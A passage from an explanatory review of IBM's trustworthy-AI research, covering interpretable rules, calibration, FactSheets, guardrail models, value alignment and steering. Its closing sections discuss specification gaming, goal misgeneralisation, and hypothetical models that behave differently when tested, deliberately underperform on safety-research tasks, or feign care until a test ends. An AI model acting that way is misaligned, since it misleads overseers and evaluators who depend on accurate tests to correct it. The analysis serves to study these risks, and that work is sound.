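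If she has such doubts about 20 per cent of repayers and 50 per cent of defaulters, the team with the two-level model has an error rate of 20 per cent. This is no better than the model alone, because her evidence never changes a decision. With three levels, the error rate falls to 17.6 per cent.

The general proof uses Chernoff information, the measure of separability that Dutta and colleagues later applied to fairness. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of repayers at two levels, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the shares of defaulters. Then for any $u$ between 0 and 1,

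$$(p_1+p_2)^{1-u}(q_1+q_2)^{u}\;\ge\;p_1^{1-u}q_1^{u}+p_2^{1-u}q_2^{u}$$

The two sides are equal only if both levels have the same likelihood ratio. For the two yeses in the example, with $u=1/2$, the left side is 0.52 and the right side is 0.47. Splitting a level therefore reduces the sum in the definition of Chernoff information. This increases the Chernoff information, so the lowest achievable error falls faster as evidence accumulates.

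The authors conclude that a team with more than two levels always has a lower probability of error. This is slightly too strong for a single decision. An extra level can't hurt a person who uses it correctly, but if the officer's doubts never had a ratio below 0.7, she would accept every weak yes anyway and the team would gain nothing.

Varshney and colleagues list several limits of their analysis. They assume that the machine's evidence and the person's are independent once the true outcome is fixed, although in practice the two would often overlap. They also work with the true probabilities instead of finite data, which makes every kind of model equally accurate from the start. They don't claim that more levels make a model more interpretable, and they note that people can absorb only so many. Their model also does not distinguish a readable rule from a black box that reports its confidence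 score in a few steps. Nothing in the lending example is readable, yet the team still improves. The theorem is a good argument for stating confidence, but the case for readable models needs a different argument, based on safety.

### Rules that people can read

Varshney counts readable models as inherently safe design, because people can spot misleading patterns in them. One of IBM's main methods for producing such models is Boolean rule learning. The software turns each feature into yes-or-no terms and records in a truth table which terms hold for each training case. A tiny table for predicting default might look like this:

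| Borrower | Missed a payment | Debt above 60% of income | New account this year | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner selects some of the terms and joins them with OR. Selecting the first two reproduces the outcomes exactly, while adding the third would wrongly flag borrower C. If $a_{ij}$ is the entry for case $i$ and term $j$, and $w_j$ is 1 for a selected term and 0 otherwise, the prediction is

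$$\hat{y}_i=(a_{i1}\wedge w_1)\vee(a_{i2}\wedge w_2)\vee\dots\vee(a_{in}\wedge w_n)$$

where $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR. Malioutov and Varshney took this formulation in 2013 from group testing, in which doctors mix blood from several army recruits and test the mixture. A mixture tests positive if any recruit in it has the disease, just as a case is positive if any selected term holds.

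*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) builds rules from clauses that can each join several conditions with AND. Fifty possible conditions allow about a million billion clauses, far too many to list. The algorithm starts with a few clauses and works out how much it would help to cover each positive case that the current rule handles badly. It then searches for a new clause with few conditions that covers the most valuable positive cases and few negative ones. It repeats this until no new clause would help. The user sets a limit on the rule's total length, counting one for each clause and one for each condition in it.

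The method achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 standard datasets, and none of the three recent rival methods did so on more than two. It can prove that its rule is the best possible only on small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand cases. On the largest datasets, it relies on time limits and random samples.

The best-known result comes from a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran on explainable machine learning. As *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes, the data covered around 10,000 applicants for home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against their house as needed. The label recorded whether they fell 90 days behind on repayments. According to Varshney, IBM's entry won first prize. Its rule accepts an applicant who meets either of these conditions:

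- at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk score of at least 70, and balances of at most 63 per cent of their credit limits
- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, a score of at least 76, and balances of at most 78 per cent

Under the rule, an applicant with 22 satisfactory accounts, a score of 80 and balances at 70 per cent qualifies, but the same applicant with one more satisfactory account fails. A lender can find this oddity by reading the rule closely, but might never have noticed it in a black box. There may be a reason for it in the data, which the lender would want to know before using the rule.

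### Explanations added afterwards

Many tools explain a black-box model's predictions after it makes them, for instance by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one case. Wei, Nair and colleagues, including Varshney, point out in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) that such explanations do not fully match the model. An unusual case can look harmless in the explanation and still produce a harmful prediction. Explaining a black box afterwards is therefore not inherently safe design, because the original model still makes the predictions.

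Manning's draft chapter *Interpretability and explainability* sorts explanations by audience. It lists Boolean rules and other readable models for regulators, while most of its methods for decision makers approximate a model or explain single predictions. This division fits poorly with the safety argument, because decision makers are best placed to catch an unusual case but get explanations that may hide it.

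Wei and colleagues also give a way to measure how badly a model could surprise its users. They compare the model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that experts already consider safe, such as an established credit score, and look for the largest difference $D$ between their outputs:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

The *certification set* $\mathcal{C}$ should contain every input the model could conceivably receive, including a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The likelihood of each input doesn't matter, which fits a definition of safety that accounts for unknown probabilities.

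This *maximum deviation* is much easier to calculate for interpretable models. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and makes the same prediction throughout each one. To compare two trees, the software only has to check regions that overlap, so trees with 10 and 8 regions need at most 80 comparisons. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature, and the software can often maximise these one at a time. For ensembles of many trees, the software calculates upper and lower bounds on the deviation. The paper leaves methods designed for neural networks to future work.

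One case study compared a decision tree for mortgage approval with a newer additive model. The additive model's predicted chances of approval were furthest above the tree's for applicants who had debts of more than 52 per cent of income but had asked for preapproval. A lender might well prefer the tree's predictions for these applicants. In the group where the additive model's predictions were furthest below the tree's, they varied sensibly with income and property value, while the tree gave every applicant a 65 per cent chance.

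The paper therefore treats a large deviation from the reference model as a reason to investigate, not as a danger in itself. A small deviation isn't proof of safety either. If the reference model wrongly refuses some group of applicants, a new model that copies it will repeat the error and have a deviation of zero.

### Stated confidence and the reject option

An explanation may not reveal that a model has too little information about a case, so *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) argues for communicating uncertainty as well. To be useful, the stated confidence should be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80 per cent of the cases given an 80 per cent chance of being positive should turn out positive.

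However, calibration is measured on average, so a model that gives every applicant the overall repayment rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, as with the lender whose estimate of 80 per cent should have been 31 per cent.

If a model's confidence is calibrated, a designer can add a *reject option*, so that the model makes no prediction when its confidence is too low and a person decides instead. If a wrong prediction is ten times as bad as referring the case to a person, the case should be referred whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. Varshney's example is a skin-diagnosis system that leaves low-confidence cases to a dermatologist.

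Many classifiers measure confidence by how far a case lies from the decision boundary, the line where the prediction flips. Varshney and Alemzadeh warned that this is misleading where data are sparse. Suppose a model sets the log-odds that an employee will resign at −2 plus 0.4 for each year since their last promotion. The predicted chance is 50 per cent at five years and 99 per cent at 17 years. But if almost all the training data concern people promoted within the past ten years, the 99 per cent mostly reflects the assumption that the log-odds keep rising in a straight line, and the model would be too confident to decline the case. A safer system would also check how much training data lies near each new case.

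### FactSheets

People who buy or audit a system need information about the whole system as well as about single predictions. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a document for this, modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer assures buyers in writing that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers a system's purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of its data and versions). Safety here includes fairness, explainability and distribution shift.

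The supplier fills in the FactSheet using its own test results. The authors proposed that this be voluntary at first. The supplier may add results later but not remove any, and each change to the system requires a new version. The supplier may withhold some details for competitive reasons. The authors held that suppliers should not choose the metrics and test conditions, since they might pick flattering ones. But the authors knew of no standard test for distribution shift, for example, so in practice a voluntary FactSheet leaves much of that choice to the supplier.

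Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019), in *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, asked nine developers to document their own models, starting from a sample with 39 questions. The developers valued the idea but struggled with the task. For one FactSheet, it took several hours over two days to recover how a data scientist had transformed a table of just 1,000 rows. Most assumed that bias would not be an issue, though further questions showed that in some cases it could be. Six of the nine tried again with ten questions and still found it difficult and slow.

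IBM's researchers then developed a seven-step method that begins by asking a FactSheet's future readers what they need. Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues had used it for nearly two dozen models when they published *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020). For *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind followed a health-care AI organisation that tried the method on four models, and interviewed 16 people. Team members spent between 6 and 24 hours each on a FactSheet. One team member skipped the consultation with readers to save time and then had to rewrite much of the document.

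Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheets to their earlier documentation, but a business analyst could not tell from the reported metrics what a good score was. Three IBM researchers who had all helped devise the method carried out the evaluation. It measured satisfaction but did not test whether anyone chose or used a model better as a result.

### What the toolkits supply

IBM has released much of this work as free software or teaching material.

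| Toolkit | Main contents |
|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360 | Boolean rule learning; typical training cases to compare with a new one; contrastive explanations, which show what would have changed a prediction |
| Uncertainty Quantification 360 | Methods for estimating and recalibrating a model's confidence, and metrics for checking it |
| AI FactSheets 360 | A website with the seven-step method and example FactSheets |
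| In-Context Explainability 360 | Three methods for tracing a language model's output to parts of its prompt |

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of these. Some of its methods alter the prompt and measure how the output changes, which works on any model. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input and require access to the model's internals. A user could find out which retrieved passage an answer draws on, or which words in a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, make it work. All of these methods add explanations afterwards and have the gap that Wei and colleagues described in 2022, but large language models have no readable rule to use instead.

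### Whether people decide better

The distributed-detection theorem assumes that the person combines both sources of evidence correctly. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, including Varshney, 2020) studies a common error called *anchoring*, in which a person sees a suggested answer and doesn't move far enough from it. The paper represents this by raising the likelihood ratio of the machine's message to a power $\beta$ above 1. In the lending example, a $\beta$ of 2.5 raises the weak yes's likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 2.8. The doubtful officer then accepts it, and the benefit of the third level disappears.

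In their first experiment, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers told them during training that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. In the test, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions and varied how long participants had to answer. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time when they had 25 seconds. The size of the effect of extra time is quite uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

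The second experiment had 479 participants, who could see three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. Some worked without the AI. Others got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, and one group with this timing also saw the confidence labelled as low or high. Another group had constant timing, and another had random timing.

| Group | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
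|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, with label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right 60 per cent of the time, so no group did better with its help than people did without it. Stating the confidence helped when the AI was unsure and wrong, but it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's answer. No group saw the label without the adjusted timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The participants were amateurs with only 15 practice cases, and experts might resist bad advice better.

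Rastogi and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations that supported the AI's decision tended to increase over-reliance on it.

### Trust and warranted trust

These findings support the common criticism that programmes like IBM's seek trust when they should seek *warranted* trust, meaning reliance that depends on how good a system is. Arnold and colleagues wrote that suppliers who publish FactSheets can gain "a competitive advantage by capturing consumers' trust", but a flattering FactSheet could capture that trust as well as an accurate one. Participants in the second experiment heard that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the test, and a correct figure in a FactSheet could mislead users in the same way after a distribution shift. The criticism applies less to the experiments, which measured misplaced reliance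 directly.

In *Humble AI* (2023), Knowles, D'Cruz, Varshney and colleagues discuss the harm of misplaced distrust, when systems treat trustworthy people as untrustworthy. They argue that designers give too much weight to the harm of trusting the wrong person and too little to the harm of turning away the right one. Suppose the lender in the example has no loan officer and counts a bad loan as five times worse than a wrongful refusal. The threshold rises from 1 to 5, so only a strong yes is enough. The lender then accepts 6 of every 100 defaulters instead of 30, but refuses 46 of every 100 repayers instead of 10.

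The lender can count the defaults it avoids, but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues argue that public distrust of AI partly reflects people's reasonable fear of being refused when they would have repaid. Explaining the decision better would do little to reduce that fear. Lowering the approval threshold would reduce it, but would also lead to more defaults.

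In their paper on intersectional resistance, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues argue that marginalised people can have legitimate reasons to refuse trust altogether. On their account, trusting someone involves being willing to depend on them as well as believing they are competent. A person whom a welfare office has mistreated for years might accept that its new model is accurate and still not want the office to have it. Explanations and FactSheets do not answer that objection, because it concerns who controls the system and what they will do with it. A company that measured its success by how many people trusted its AI would count this person's refusal as a failure, even if it was well founded.

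## Value alignment, from loss functions to language models

Value alignment means making a system's behaviour follow the values of specified people or communities. Varshney's early proposal, in the Carnegie talk, was to encode all of a society's values in the loss function. The proposal left open how practitioners would identify those values and what they should do when people disagree.

The book's chapter on value alignment divides the task into four questions: whether to work on the problem at all, which attributes of trustworthiness matter for it, which metrics measure them, and what range of each metric is acceptable. The answers can depend on each other. For example, a lender might care more about explanations if its model decides alone than if a loan officer can overrule it. The book represents such answers as *conditional preference networks*, diagrams that show which preferences depend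 on which others.

Combining several people's answers is harder. Suppose a regulator ranks fairness first, then accuracy, then explainability. The lender ranks accuracy first, then explainability, then fairness, and a borrowers' group ranks explainability first, then fairness, then accuracy. Two of the three prefer fairness to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to explainability, and two prefer explainability to fairness. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no loss function can represent them all, and someone has to choose another way to decide.

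### Learning a norm from examples

People often can't state their values precisely but can show them. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf, Varshney and colleagues (2018) used this in policy orchestration, a method they tested on the video game Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. The method relies on *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action.

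Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. He earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if he is caught and 1 for every step. Two capsules each scare the ghosts for a short time, and while the ghosts are scared, Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points apiece. The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the norm, and the agent had to learn it from examples.

The researchers started with 100 demonstration games played by a program they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. The program acted at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. They then used *inverse reinforcement learning* to estimate a reward that would explain the program's behaviour. In the estimated reward, eating a ghost was about four times as bad as losing the game. They trained a constrained policy on this reward. On average, it ate 0.03 ghosts per game and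 scored 1,269, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. Separately, they trained a reward-seeking policy on the ordinary score, and it averaged 1,676 out of a possible 2,170.

An *orchestrator* then learned which policy to use at each step. After each step it received a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$\lambda\,(r_C+\gamma V_C)+(1-\lambda)\,(r_R+\gamma V_R)$$

Here $r_C$ and $r_R$ are the immediate rewards under the learned norm and the ordinary score, $V_C$ and $V_R$ are the expected rewards under each policy from the next position onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The user sets $\lambda$, the weight on the norm.

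With moderate weights, the orchestrator used the policy trained to score points until Pac-Man ate a capsule, used the constrained policy while the ghosts were scared, and then switched back. The researchers combined two trained policies instead of mixing the rewards before training so that anyone watching could see which policy was in use.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with the weight. At 0.215 or below it ate many ghosts, and at 0.22 or above it ate almost none. A designer who gave the norm a fifth of the weight would therefore get an agent that usually broke it. The immediate rewards roughly explain the threshold. On the researchers' scale, eating a ghost carries a penalty of about 930 under the learned norm and earns 200 points in the game, so the two cancel out when the weight $\lambda$ is about 0.18. *MORAL* (2022), a later method, infers the weight from answers to questions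 it selects, so nobody has to set it by hand.

The experiment was also easier than most real problems. Apart from a constant, the orchestrator's only input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which a designer would choose only if they already knew what the norm was about. The learned reward also gives credit for dots and victories, so the constrained policy mixes the norm with ordinary play, though *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes the temptation to call it the ethical policy.

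### Alignment Studio

With language models, an organisation can start from rules it has already written down. Developers usually train these models to avoid widely recognised harms, such as hate speech. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) argue that this training can never cover everything a particular user needs. For example, a medical application should not treat the names of body parts as profanity, and a bank may not want its chatbot to mention competitors.

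Their system adapts a model to a written policy in three stages, which they call Framers, Instructors and Auditors. They demonstrated it on IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies. They wanted to build a general assistant for employees that follows the guidelines on any topic.

The Framers stage turns the document into training data, because a model trained on the raw text would learn its vocabulary but not how to apply the rules. The team extracted paragraphs, questions and answers, and highlighted cases, and used other language models to generate 100,000 further examples from them. About 76,000 remained for training after the team removed malformed examples and set some aside for testing. The team also wrote scenarios that comply with a policy, violate it or need more information. In one, an employee declines to tell a friend about a confidential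 deal. The system can also draw on a structured map of organisations, people and their relationships, because applying a rule against working for competitors, for example, requires knowing who the competitors are.

The Instructors stage trains the model. It can use a separate measure of success for each value and weight these measures when they conflict. In the Auditors stage, people try to make the new model break the rules and compare its answers with those of a model that never saw the training data. If both models fail, the new one needs more or better data. The training may have damaged the new model if it does worse than the other.

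In one test, an employee asks what inside information about IBM's new venture fund to send to a brother who runs a start-up. The original model defines inside information without answering the question. The aligned model answers "None" and explains why. Another employee asks what to be careful about when volunteering as an open-source developer. The original model warns against letting the volunteering affect work at IBM, while the aligned model refers the employee to IBM's open-source guidelines. Achintalwar and colleagues prefer the aligned model's answer, though it tells the employee little more than which document to read.

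These are selected examples, and the paper reports no overall scores. For the demonstration, the team fine-tuned the model on the examples generated from the document and had both models retrieve relevant text before answering. The paper reports no test of its method for handling conflicting values.

### The case against one set of values

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) makes a political argument for tools like this. *Coloniality* is domination that outlasts colonial rule, including domination over what counts as knowledge. He argues that companies practise it when they treat their own ethics as universally correct and build them into models that others can't change.

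Varshney criticises companies that offer a model only through their own servers, because this prevents communities from retraining it. He also objects that these companies start from Western moral theories, which look for principles that hold everywhere, and that they accept values only as explicit instructions, when many cultures teach morality through stories, images or ritual. He questions even values such as helpfulness and harmlessness, asking, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?"

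His alternative draws on a Hindu distinction between two kinds of duty. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* covers duties that depend on context, so a doctor may lie to a patient to prevent shock. The common duties he names are close to the honesty and harmlessness that he criticises companies for imposing. His argument therefore supports adding context-dependent duties better than it supports rejecting common ones.

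The technical proposal resembles the Pac-Man system. Communities would express their values as *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify an open model with little compute, and share them in a public library. An orchestrator would choose which adapters to apply in each context. Varshney noted that nobody had yet demonstrated such an orchestrator with language models.

Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Scopes of Alignment*, turn the argument into a classification with three dimensions. *Competence* is the knowledge, skills or behaviours the model should learn. *Transience* separates general lessons, such as not stealing, from those tied to a time or place, such as getting a manager's approval before booking flights. *Audience* ranges from one person through a small group and a community to everybody. They write that most research concerns general behaviours for everybody.

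The classification matters in practice because a developer can train general lessons into a model in advance, but has to supply temporary ones while the model is running, for instance with an adapter. The authors also hope that narrowing the scope will avoid many conflicts of values, because smaller groups disagree less.

Their own example shows the difficulty. They imagine a mental-health system that emphasises individual therapy in the United States and family and social harmony in China, where relatives might need access to its output. But a Chinese patient may have good reason to keep something from their family. Treating a country as a single audience is a smaller version of the mistake they attribute to companies. The paper does not settle how to choose the right scope.

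### Granite Guardian

Another approach leaves the language model alone and adds a *guardrail model*, which checks what goes in and what comes out. IBM's is Granite Guardian, which Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, introduced in versions with 2 billion and 8 billion weights. It detects several kinds of risk:

- **Harmful content:** social bias, profanity, violence, sexual content and unethical behaviour, in prompts or responses
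- **Jailbreaks:** in prompts only
- **Errors when answering from retrieved documents:** irrelevant documents, claims the documents don't support, and answers that miss the question

The model receives a text and a written definition of one risk, and answers yes or no. The software adds up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each answer, then uses the two totals to calculate a probability of risk. Users can set their own threshold or write their own definitions, though the authors warn that new definitions need testing.

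Three people labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs. The team then chose 1,000 more that early versions of the model found hard to classify. It also generated artificial examples, including harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful requests disguised with one or more of 24 strategies. All 18 annotators listed in the paper lived in the United States, a narrow source of values of the kind Varshney had criticised.

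On a combined set of harm benchmarks, the larger Granite model's AUC was 0.871. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one. The best of Meta's Llama Guard models reached 0.841. IBM's smaller model reached 0.782, slightly below a Llama Guard model half its size. Google's ShieldGemma models did worse, but the researchers ran them with only their "dangerous content" policy, which probably missed other harms in the tests. At detecting unsupported claims, the larger Granite model averaged 0.854, behind a specialised rival at 0.873.

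At a threshold where the larger model wrongly flags about 10 per cent of harmless texts, it catches 68 per cent of harmful ones. Roughly 40 per cent of the benchmark texts are harmful, but in an office chatbot the share of harmful messages might be 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 messages, the model would catch 68 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 990 others, so about one alarm in 16 would be correct. A threshold chosen on the benchmark would therefore be wrong for the office chatbot, as in mismatched hypothesis testing.

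GuardBench, an outside test from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has 40 datasets in five languages. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the top four Granite Guardian models scored 85 or 86 per cent, while the best competitor scored 82. IBM had trained its models only on English, so their performance in other languages depended heavily on the underlying language model.

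Granite Guardian 4.1 is the current version on IBM's page *Granite trust, safety and security*. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes it as a direct replacement for version 3.3 that adds risk definitions. The series now also covers risks from AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. IBM has since released Granite 4.2 language models.

Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that their models lack context. Their example of a harmful prompt is "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" Either a thief or someone locked out of their own phone might ask this.

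### AI Steerability 360

*Steering* is any deliberate, lightweight change to a language model's behaviour. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a free toolkit for comparing and combining steering methods, grouped by where each one intervenes. In the paper's notation, $p_\theta(x)$ is a model with weights $\theta$ responding to a prompt $x$.

| Where | Notation | What changes | Example |
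|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | The prompt | Adding worked examples |
| Structure | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | The weights or architecture | Fine-tuning |
| State | $p_\theta^h(x)$ | Internal activity during a run | Adding a vector to a layer's activations |
| Output | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | How the model chooses its words | Searching for responses that score well |

One state method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of responses that do and don't show some behaviour, such as flattering the user's opinions. It averages the difference in the model's internal activations between the two and subtracts that average while the model runs. In the toolkit's demonstration, a user states a position and asks whether the model agrees or disagrees with a claim. Without steering, the model agreed with the user's position. With steering, it replied that it was an AI without opinions.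 Miehling and colleagues call this reply more balanced, and it is less flattering, but it doesn't answer the question.

The evaluation tools measure how well a method achieves its aim and what else it changes. In one test, researchers steered a small model to pay more attention to instructions such as "do not use any commas". They measured how often it followed the instructions and used another model to rate the quality of its responses. The model followed instructions most often at a steering strength of about 10 to 15. Beyond that, both instruction-following and quality fell. In another test, combining a state method with an output method gave a better balance between truthful and informative answers than either did alone.

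### When local values are harmful

These tools work as well for bad values as for good ones. Achintalwar and colleagues give examples of rules a developer might need to follow, including a Chinese requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values. They say that they may not agree with every example, but that their values are not universal and they should not impose them.

In response to the related worry that models with few controls are dangerous, Varshney cites an argument by Bommasani and colleagues that open models add negligible risk beyond what already exists. He also calls such worries paternalistic and says a decolonial approach should dismantle them.

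The claim about negligible risk dates from 2023 and would need rechecking for each more capable open model. The charge of paternalism is strongest when the people choosing the values are also the people affected. In Alignment Studio's main example, however, an employer wrote the rules for an assistant that its employees use. Varshney's framework raises the same problem, since context-dependent duties can vary with a person's social position. He reports the criticism that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and cites the reply that caste can be separated from Hinduism.

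To make that separation, someone has to judge a local custom by a broader standard, such as not harming others. The common duties could provide that standard, but an open model lets its user remove them. Varshney points to a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose developer had undone its safety training. Local control, which can protect a community from a distant company, does little to protect people from powerful members of their own community.

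### Highly capable systems

Much alignment research elsewhere concerns systems that may become too capable for people to supervise reliably, but it shares several problems with IBM's work. One is *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. Noothigattu and colleagues were partly responding to this problem.

Distribution shift is another shared problem. If every scared ghost in training were blue, an agent could learn to avoid blue objects instead of scared ghosts. It would behave correctly until it met a scared ghost of another colour. Alignment researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Varied training data or worst-case training can help with it, as they can with a diagnostic model used in a new hospital.

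IBM's framework is much less useful against a system that hides its aims. In the formula for a safety reserve, $\theta$ stands for the unknown conditions of use, and the formula doesn't account for a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test. A designer could include being unobserved among those conditions, but could not directly measure the risk there, because that would require observing the model.

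Other parts of the programme have the same weakness. A FactSheet reports test results, a reject option relies on the model's stated confidence, and a guardrail model checks for harmful text, which may be absent from deliberately poor work. Suppose a model quietly did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matching tasks described as work on making AI more capable. A comparison like those in AI Fairness 360 would reveal the gap, but only if someone thought to run matching tasks under both descriptions.

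In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney wrote that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" have the same essence, although people now use the first term for present harms, especially to marginalised groups, and the second for preventing human extinction from AI, "as remote a possibility as that seems". He hoped that an approach with different policies for different contexts could address both concerns.

His group has since proposed the Shepherd Test for superintelligent systems in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025). This conceptual test, based on relations between humans and animals, assesses whether an AI supports the wellbeing of a less intelligent agent in its care, how it influences or controls that agent for its own ends, and how it morally justifies the balance between the agent's wellbeing and those ends.

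This test covers a situation the book's framework leaves out, where the system has more power than those it affects. But to pass, an AI must show that it can both manipulate and care for a weaker agent, so the test partly measures capability. A shepherd can look after sheep well, have reasons for sending them to slaughter and explain those reasons clearly. An AI that recognised the test could also act caringly only until it was over.
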